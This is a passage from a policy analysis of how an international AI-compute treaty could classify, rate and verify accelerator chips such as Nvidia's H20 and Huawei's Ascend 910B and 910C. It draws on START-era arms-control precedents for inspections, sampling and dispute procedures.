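If the package is the unit of comparison, the 910C is a new type under the first three rules, because it has two computing dies and the 910B has one. Compared die by die, it is very hard to distinguish from a pair of 910B1s. Half of the 910C's estimated TPP is 6,000 to 6,250. The later 910B1 has 24 active cores instead of 25, so at the same clock speed its TPP would be 6,144, which is within 3 percent of either end of that range. *AMLA* gives each 910C die 64 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, the same as the 910B1. These figures also confirm the package totals of 128 gigabytes and 3.2 terabytes per second, which earlier rested on an assumption about the memory stacks.

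*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes an on-chip network between the 910C's two dies, which a pair of separate 910Bs lacks, and Zuo and colleagues say that the dies share all eight memory stacks. A model too large for one 910B could therefore run inside a single 910C without using slower outside links. This is an improvement, but under all four rules the 910C would count as no more than a 910B with twice the memory and twice the arithmetic.

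Whether the 910C is counted by package or by die hardly matters for a limit on total computing power. Two 910B1s, at 6,400 each, together count as 0.81 of an H100, and one 910C counts as 0.76 to 0.79. The choice matters a great deal for a limit on the number of chips, because a cap of 100,000 would allow 100,000 910Cs if it counted packages and only 50,000 if it counted dies. Counting dies would follow START's rule for missiles stored in stages.

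Counting dies alone would create its own distortion. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's accelerators, lists two computing dies in each Ascend 950 chip, the same number as in a 910C. A die count would therefore count the two chips equally, although the 950's TPP is about a third lower. To avoid this, each kind of die would need its own rating.

### One rating for several grades

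The parties could avoid arguments over the 910B's grades by giving them all one rating, as START did with variants. Suppose a state holds 10,000 each of the 910B1, 910B3 and 910B4:

| Single rating | Rated total (millions of TPP) | Difference from the actual 158.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest grade, 6,400 | 192.0 | +21% |
| Average grade, 5,296 | 158.9 | None |
| Slowest grade, 4,480 | 134.4 | −15% |

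If the treaty rated every grade at the average, each 910B1 would provide 21 percent more computing power than the treaty counted against the state's allowance, so the state would keep its 910B1s and sell the other grades abroad. Rating every grade as the fastest would remove this hidden surplus but overcount each 910B4 by 43 percent. The owner of an overcounted Minuteman III could load more warheads onto it, but a state can't add working cores to a defective die. It could only throw the die away or accept the overcount.

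Scher and colleagues propose that broken and defective chips count as functional until inspectors certify their destruction. This prevents a state from hiding working chips among supposedly defective ones. The clause deals with whole chips, though, and does not specify how to count a working chip with a few defective cores.

Huawei's current chips also come in several grades under a single name. The Ascend 950DT has 36, 32 or 28 matrix cores and 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory, according to Lockwood. The fastest grade performs 547 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Huawei advertises a server with eight 950DTs that performs 3.40 quadrillion operations per second in total, or 425 trillion per chip, which matches the speed Lockwood lists for a 28-core chip of the same family. Rating that server by the fastest 950DT would overstate its speed by 29 percent.

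### Which label each owner would want

If a treaty caps total computing power, a state wants the lowest available rating for each chip it holds. The chips would count against the state that holds them, so China would care about the H20's label as much as about Huawei's chips. These ratings are in H100s, with the 910C counted by package:

| Chip | Label its holder would want | Five percent rule | Reduced-load rule | START rule | Formula, by TPP |
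|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | New type, 0.15 | New type, 0.15 | H100, 1.00 | Variant of H100, 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 910B1 | Original 910, 0.32 | New type, 0.40 | New type, 0.40 | New type, 0.40, or variant of 910, 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 910B4 | New type, 0.28 | New type, 0.28 | Cut-down 910B1, 0.40 | Same type as 910B1 | 0.28 |
| 910C | Original 910, 0.32 | New type, 0.76–0.79 | New type, 0.76–0.79 | New type, 0.76–0.79 | 0.76–0.79 |

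China would thus want to call the 910B1 old and the 910B4 new, although they probably share a die design. Its arguments would depend on the rule. Under the five percent rule, it would dispute the original 910's performance. Under the reduced-load rule, it would cite the H20's extra memory stack as proof that the chip is more than a cut-down H100. Under the START rule, it would have no good argument about the H20 and would focus on the 910B's die size. Under a formula, it would argue for leaving memory and vector units out of the calculation.

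Nvidia would want the same classification as its customers, because a chip that runs language models faster than an H100 but uses 15 percent as much allowance would be extremely attractive. The US government would want such chips in China to use more allowance, but it might regret that rule when American companies held cut-down chips of their own.

A ban on new types would reverse most of these preferences. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 one after another. Under SALT II's allowance of one new type, it could have sold only one of them unless it called the others variants. Huawei would present the 910B as a modernized 910 and the 910C as two 910Bs.

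START's throw-weight rule suggests a way to discourage states from declaring a new chip under an old type's name. When the Topol-M flew with a heavier payload, the accountable throw-weight rose for every SS-25. If a faster variant likewise raised the rating of its whole type, calling the 910B1 a 910 would increase the count for each original 910 from 0.32 to 0.40. A state with many original 910s would then prefer to declare the 910B1 as a new type.

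### Typing by die, by package or by formula

Classifying chips by die has the advantage that a die is hard to alter after manufacture and expensive to redesign. The H100, H800, H200 and H20 all use the same Hopper die, so a single treaty entry would cover all four and any further names Nvidia invented. The rule would also correctly classify the 910B as a new type because its die is new, whatever Huawei called it. The main objection is that the rule counts capacity against a state even if that capacity may have been permanently disabled. If Nvidia permanently disabled most of the H20's arithmetic, a rating of 1.0 overstates its training capacity by a factor of nearly seven, and sellers lose their reason to offer weaker chips.

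Customers buy packages, and inspectors could count the packages in a server without opening them. A package's memory is also part of what makes it useful. But the package is the easiest thing for a maker to change. Nvidia could turn an H20 into a new type by adding or removing one memory stack, and Huawei could halve its chip count by putting twice as many dies in each package.

Makers gain nothing by renaming a chip under a formula, and the formula can rate a new product on the day it appears. It handles the 910B's grades better than any list of types because it rates each grade by its performance. Its weakness is that makers design chips around whatever it measures, as Nvidia did with the H20. A formula that relies on advertised speed also misses any disabled capacity that an owner could switch back on.

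These three products suggest combining several classification rules, though three cases are thin support for a general rule. The die would determine the type, so a cut-down or renamed chip would keep the type of the original. Each package would be a declared variant, with its number of dies and its memory on record. A formula covering both arithmetic and memory would supply the rating, using the die's full speed unless the owner could show that the missing part was permanently disabled. An H20 would be rated 1.0 unless its owner could prove that the rating should be 0.15. START put a similar burden of proof on the owner of a large bomber.

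## Checking a declared chip type and settling disagreements

If a state claimed a lower rating for a chip than its die could support, whether to accept the claim would depend, as with a converted bomber, on what the other side could see and what the owner could undo. That decision would determine whether each H20 counted as 0.15 or 1.00 of an H100. Nobody has negotiated checks for such a claim, so the best available guides are START's procedures and recent studies of how inspectors might verify AI agreements.

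### What inspectors could see

Satellites can photograph the fins on a B-52, but they can't see accelerators in racks indoors. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that infrared images may reveal a data center by its heat. They don't show which chips are producing it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. SALT II's test relied on differences visible from a distance, so it has no useful chip equivalent. START is a better model because its inspectors could examine the item up close. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physical inspections of data centers immediately.

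The easiest check is to read serial numbers, but Scher and Thiergart warn that plain serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly helped ship servers to China illegally and staged non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that equipment works and to examine its labels for tampering. Those steps would expose a non-working replica, but not a working H200 with an H20's label.

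An X-ray of the closed package should show how many dies and memory stacks it contains and how large they are. Measuring their size takes little precision. If the original Ascend 910's 456-square-millimeter die is square, each side is about 21 millimeters long, and a 5 percent change in area would change each side by about half a millimeter. Commercial X-ray tools can resolve details of 0.3 to 1 micrometer, according to a US National Institute of Standards and Technology paper, *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026).

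X-rays are much less useful for showing which circuits work, because the fuses that switch off a core are usually smaller than a micrometer. Fonseca and colleagues write that the chip industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging of details below half a micrometer. Their experimental tool can resolve wires 160 nanometers wide, but they first had to thin the chip to about 12 micrometers, which would ruin a product. Scanning roughly 1,200 cubic micrometers took just over ten hours. At that rate, scanning the same depth across Nvidia's 814-square-millimeter Hopper die would take about 2,600 years, or about 500 years at the two-hour pace the researchers consider possible. Inspectors would therefore need to know where the fuses were and scan only those spots.

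Laboratories can also take a chip apart layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues recommend this for a random sample of chips when inspectors do not trust the maker's specifications. The scans would show how many operations the circuits can perform per clock cycle, and inspectors could measure the clock speed from, for example, the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Multiplying the two gives the chip's peak operations per second. The work is slow because modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory could speed it up by taking many copies of the chip apart at once, each down to a different layer.

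In a supervised performance test, inspectors run their own program on the chip and time it. The result shows only the chip's minimum capability, because the owner may have slowed it down for the test. A result of 989 trillion operations per second shows that the chip is not an H20, even if it is labeled as one, but a result of 148 trillion could come from an H20 or a slowed-down faster chip. START's throw-weight rule guarded against a similar tactic, in which a country could understate a missile's capacity by testing it with a light load.

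Timing tests provide more detail about the hardware. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented five Nvidia chips and measured how long each processor block took to reach different parts of memory. The blocks of the V100, an older chip, did not fall into separate groups. The H200's 132 blocks fell into two groups of 66, and the B200's 148 into two groups of 74, one on each of its two dies. Crossing between the B200's dies added 30 clock cycles, and crossing between the two halves of the H200's cache added 31. The H200 has only one computing die, so the delay alone does not show how many dies a package contains. The test would probably distinguish an H20, with its 78 active blocks, from an H200. It would not show whether the H20's other blocks were permanently disabled, because Alpay and Alpay do not try to establish that the firmware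 is genuine.

Another test uses tiny rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that these appear between GPU models but not between chips of the same model. The test may not distinguish an H20 from an H100, since they share a die design, but that would be an advantage under a treaty that classified chips by die.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to recognize individual chips instead. They made each chip's processor blocks race to update a shared counter, because the order in which the blocks finish depends partly on small manufacturing differences. Among 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. With such a fingerprint, inspectors could establish a chip's type once and recognize the chip later.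 Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the method works for large numbers of chips, that fingerprints stay stable after transport or temperature changes, or that an owner could not imitate them.

Each method catches different false declarations:

| False declaration | X-ray of the package | Performance test | Taking the die apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 declared as H20 | Yes, it has five memory stacks instead of six | Yes, unless the owner has slowed it | Only if the fuses differ |
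| H200 declared as H20 | Probably not, both have six stacks | Yes, unless the owner has slowed it | Only if the fuses differ |
| 910B1 declared as original 910 | Only if the dies differ in size | Yes, unless the owner has slowed it | Yes, the circuits differ |
| 910C declared as 910B1 | Yes, it has two computing dies | Yes, unless the owner has slowed it | No, the dies may be identical |

The hardest case is an H200 that its owner has slowed to the speed of an H20. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need to know how Nvidia slowed genuine H20s, and Nvidia has not published this.

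### How many chips to test

Inspectors would have to test a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips is falsely declared, a sample of *n* chips will include at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose a state declares 10,000 H20s, some of which are really H200s, and that the test always recognizes an H200:

| Falsely declared chips | Hidden computing power, in H100s | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance of catching one |
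|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | About 300 |
| 500 | 425 | About 60 |
| 1,000 | 850 | About 30 |

Large-scale cheating is therefore easy to catch with a small sample. Cheating with 100 chips is harder to catch, but it adds less than 6 percent to the state's declared computing power, which is equivalent to 1,496 H100s. The size of the sample matters less than the assumption that the test can tell the two chip types apart. If an owner can make an H200 pass as an H20, testing all 10,000 chips would not help.

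The owner must not choose which chips are checked. Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring owners to return particular chips, picked at random by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours to confirm that the chips are still in the country. They rate this method as highly effective, on a par with on-site inspections. Inspectors could also check that the returned chips are the declared type.

Avellar and Grunewald expect removing chips for inspection to cause little disruption, because data centers already replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would need about 45 replacements a year. A thorough type check that removed 300 chips would take out nearly seven times that number, so inspectors should do most of their tests with the chips still in their servers.

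### What an owner could undo

A test result is useful only as long as the chip stays as it was. The ways of cutting down a chip differ greatly in permanence:

| Cut | What it would take to undo | Permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Cores missing from the die | A new die | Highest |
| Memory stack missing from the package | Rebuilding the package in a specialized factory | Very high |
| Core switched off by a fuse that software cannot override | Repairing circuits inside the die | High |
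| Firmware limit guarded by a sealed security processor | Breaking into the enclosure or defeating the processor | Medium, but unproven |
| Core switched off by a fuse that software can override | A change of software | Low |
| Ordinary firmware limit | An update from the maker, or a successful attack on the firmware | Lowest |

This ranking is a judgment based on how the cuts work, since nobody has published a systematic comparison. Fuses appear twice because software can override some of them. Memory limits also vary in permanence. A missing stack is nearly as permanent as a missing core, but the maker could instead disable an installed stack with a fuse or firmware, and that limit would be only as permanent as the method used.

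*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that firmware limits require no physical redesign but are not meant to provide perfect security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rates firmware-based limits on computing low but expects them to be ready within a year. It rates limits built into hardware high but says they would require redesigned or retrofitted chips. Someone has already defeated a firmware limit on consumer graphics cards, and a government with physical access to the chips and years to work on them would be a much more capable opponent.

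The permanence of a firmware limit also depends on who controls the updates. Makers normally sign their firmware cryptographically so that a chip rejects anyone else's version. If Nvidia slowed the H20 with firmware, a Chinese owner would have to defeat this protection. But if Huawei limited its own chips that way, the maker, the owner and the government would all be on the same side, and Huawei could sign an update that removed the limit. Baker and colleagues plan for designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all working together against the inspectors. A treaty could therefore reasonably give an imported chip more credit for a firmware limit than a domestic one. It should not give much to either, because secret cooperation from the maker or a stolen signing key would make the limit on an imported chip just as easy to remove.

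*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure containing the chip and a "guarantee processor" that enforces agreed rules. A group of states could hold the power to change those rules. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a device would take two to five years to design and introduce, and that inspectors could add it to existing chips. They have little confidence in most of their time estimates, which assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. Until someone has built the device and others have tried to break it, a treaty should rate chips that carry it as if the device imposed no limits.

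### Conditions for a lower rating

START's conditions for taking a bomber out of the nuclear count would also work for cut-down chips, with some changes.

The most important requirement is that any cut to a chip's performance be permanent. START did not require this of bombers, and Russia's later complaint about the B-52H conversions shows that disputes can follow. A chip treaty could rate each chip at the speed it would reach if its owner removed every reversible limit. Suppose Nvidia disabled the H20's missing processor blocks with permanent fuses but slowed the remaining 78 with firmware. The H20 would then be rated at 0.59 of an H100. This rule would give makers a reason to use fuses, since only a permanent cut would lower the rating.

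Permanence is easier to test on chips than on bombers because the owner can give up a few chips. The United States was not going to let Russia dismantle a B-52, but it could hand over 100 H20s and give Russian engineers six months to try to restore their speed. Failure would be much better evidence of permanence than a look inside a weapons bay, though it would not prove that restoration was impossible. Ansari argues that this kind of hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that inspectors can detect interference even if they cannot prevent it. A blown fuse could meet this standard if restoring it left marks that a laboratory could find.

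The treaty would also need to require a visible mark, as START did for bombers whose modifications were hidden. A maker could engrave a code on the package of each cut-down chip and store the same code permanently on the die. Inspectors could use the mark to see which type the owner claimed the chip was and which group to sample from. The mark could not prove the claim, because labels can be changed. Smugglers allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

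Stronger identification needs more work. Scher and Thiergart think chips could have robust unique identities within one to three years, based on a secret cryptographic key or physical differences between chips. Many chips already have such keys, but Tee and Happel warn that an attacker with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope might extract them.

A ceiling on the number of H20s would limit the damage if the other safeguards failed. START's ceiling on conventional bombers kept the possible hidden gain to roughly a quarter of the warhead limit. A quarter of a 100,000-H100 allowance is 25,000 H100s. Each H20 restored to full speed would add 0.85 of an H100, so the equivalent ceiling is about 29,400 H20s. If the parties would tolerate only a 5 percent hidden gain, it would be about 5,900. Any H20s above the ceiling would count as full H100s. Chips with missing silicon would not need a ceiling,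 because their owner could not restore them.

START also kept modern bombers from becoming conventional for ten years. Applying the same period to chips would deny a lower rating to the Hopper die, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, until 2032, when few people would still want it. Excluding all current designs would also penalize ordinary binning, since makers would have to count partly defective dies as perfect ones. But the START rule gave the other side time to study a new plane, and new chips need study too. A better version would deny a lower rating for perhaps a year after the maker supplied samples of a new die, or until the other side finished testing them. Chips that physically lacked the cores could qualify at once.

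### Declaring types and handling disputes

Under START, each side declared its own weapons. Chips complicate this because the maker and the holder are often in different countries. China would want a low rating for the H20s it held, and the United States would want a high one. The maker's government would know the most about the die, and the holder's government would know how many chips it had. It makes sense for each to declare what it knows and for the other to have the right to test it. For Huawei chips that stay in China, the Chinese government would make both declarations and would benefit from understating them, so the American right to test would matter more.

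BIS already uses part of such a procedure for exports to China. An exporter must explain any changes to a chip's specifications since its launch or last shipment. The independent laboratory that tests the chips picks its own sample and may have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. If the exporter does not supply or commit to supplying the required certification, BIS applies a presumption of denial to the license application, which puts the burden of proof on the exporter.

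The export rule would need changes to work in a treaty. The laboratory has to confirm that a chip performs at or below its declared level, so a chip held back by removable firmware would pass. BIS also requires the laboratory to be American and can disqualify it at any time for any reason. China is unlikely to accept these terms. Baker and colleagues suggest that states may trust a third party more easily, but warn that it could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. A laboratory in a neutral country, with observers from both sides, seems a reasonable compromise for routine tests.

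During a dispute, START let the owner's throw-weight figure for a missile stand. That rule suits chips poorly because a computation finished before the dispute is settled can't be undone. An uncounted missile does no harm unless someone launches it. But in about 12 days, a thousand H20s restored to H100 speed and running at half their peak 8-bit speed could reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

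START's rule for large bombers, which put the burden of proof on the owner, is safer. Under such a rule, though, the United States could keep China's H20s at 1.00 by never being satisfied. Two limits would reduce this problem. The temporary rating should never exceed the full speed of the die, and the testing should have a deadline. The procedure might run as follows:

1. The maker's government declares the die's size, number of cores and full speed, and supplies sample chips.
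2. The holder's government declares how many chips it has and claims any lower rating, with evidence that the cut is permanent.
3. The chips count at the full speed of the die from the first day.
4. The other side has 90 days to test a random sample by a method agreed in advance.
5. If the tests support the claim, or the other side misses the deadline, the lower rating takes effect. If the holder refuses the tests, the full rating stays.

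In the meantime, the holder could store the disputed chips under seal to avoid using up its allowance. Avellar and Grunewald describe equipment that nuclear inspectors use for similar purposes, including cameras in tamper-indicating housings and laser scanners that detect movement around guarded items.

The 90-day figure is only an example, but chip disputes should be able to meet a deadline that missile disputes could not. A laboratory can run a chip as often as needed, whereas even under START each side had to check throw-weight with its own remote instruments, according to the State Department's text of the Throw-weight Protocol. START also provides a precedent for choosing the method first. Before deployment began of a missile declared new because of its weight, the two sides had to agree on how to weigh it.

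Storing reference chips would prevent a repeat of the worst problem in the SS-25 dispute, the lack of reliable measurements of the older missile. A few hundred chips of each type would fit in a cabinet, which both governments could seal. If Huawei later declared the 910B a modernized 910, inspectors could take out an original 910 and compare the two. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing chips with known devices as an approximate check on a maker's specifications. The reference chips would also settle arguments about whether to count the vector units on only one of the chips, since inspectors would test both the same way.

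A commission would still have to handle questions the tests left open, such as whether a fuse counts as permanent. Like START's commission, it could probably act only when the governments agreed. Both sides have a strong reason to cooperate, the holder because of the full rating in step 3 and the other side because of the deadline.

### Yearly products, secret designs and software updates

Chip companies release new products every year, and the dispute over the SS-25 lasted longer than most chips stay on sale. A commission that had to approve every product would soon fall behind. Classifying chips by die would reduce its work, because new dies are much less common than new product names. A new die could be counted at its full speed while inspectors studied it. Delays would then mainly affect companies that wanted a cut-down version counted at a lower speed. A company could speed up approval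 by supplying samples before the launch.

The slow development of verification hardware is a more serious problem. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters for computing would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. By then, makers would have replaced most of today's chips. Ansari also examined 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify treaties were the least mature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for more research on protecting such components from tampering. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections, sampling and external tests, with built-in mechanisms added to later chips.

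Makers also have good reason to protect their designs, since taking a die apart reveals a layout that competitors would want to see. But a treaty would add little risk for chips on the open market. TechInsights has already taken apart Huawei's chips, and Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have stolen much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips. Most type checks need only the number and size of the dies, the number of active cores and the peak speed.

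Secrecy is a stronger objection when an owner wants credit for a permanent cut. The other side would have to see how the fuses control the circuits, much as Russia would have had to examine the B-52H's electronics. Some companies would refuse. Under the proposed burden of proof, their chips would then be counted at the full rating. Chips that a company or government builds only for itself are harder to check because inspectors could not buy one for comparison, so the treaty would have to require a few samples and basic measurements.

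A chip's rating should depend on its theoretical peak speed, calculated from the number of working units, the operations each can perform per cycle, and the highest clock speed the chip can sustain. Software can make the same chip test faster from one month to the next, but most of these gains come from programs that waste less of the chip's capacity, which brings the measured speed closer to the peak without changing the peak. Inspectors could use performance tests to catch a declared peak that was too low, and they should record exactly which program and settings they used. Alpay and Alpay's method does this with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the program or the results.

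Some updates change what the hardware can do by raising the clock speed or turning on disabled units. A treaty could require the maker to report these updates. It could also follow the model of START's throw-weight rule and raise the rating of every chip that could accept such an update, whether or not its owner had installed it. This would be harsh on owners who never installed the update, but inspectors would not have to check each chip's software.

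Updates that slow a chip down deserve much less credit. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install them. An owner might also install one for an inspection and restore the old firmware afterward. Scher and Thiergart report that the H100 appears to have some protection against returning to older versions, but doubt that this protection is secure enough. Baker and colleagues suggest sending the chip unannounced queries that only the approved firmware could answer quickly enough, or using an electricity meter to confirm that the chip has been running continuously. Both methods would need testing against a determined owner before a state could safely rely on them to lower a chip's rating.
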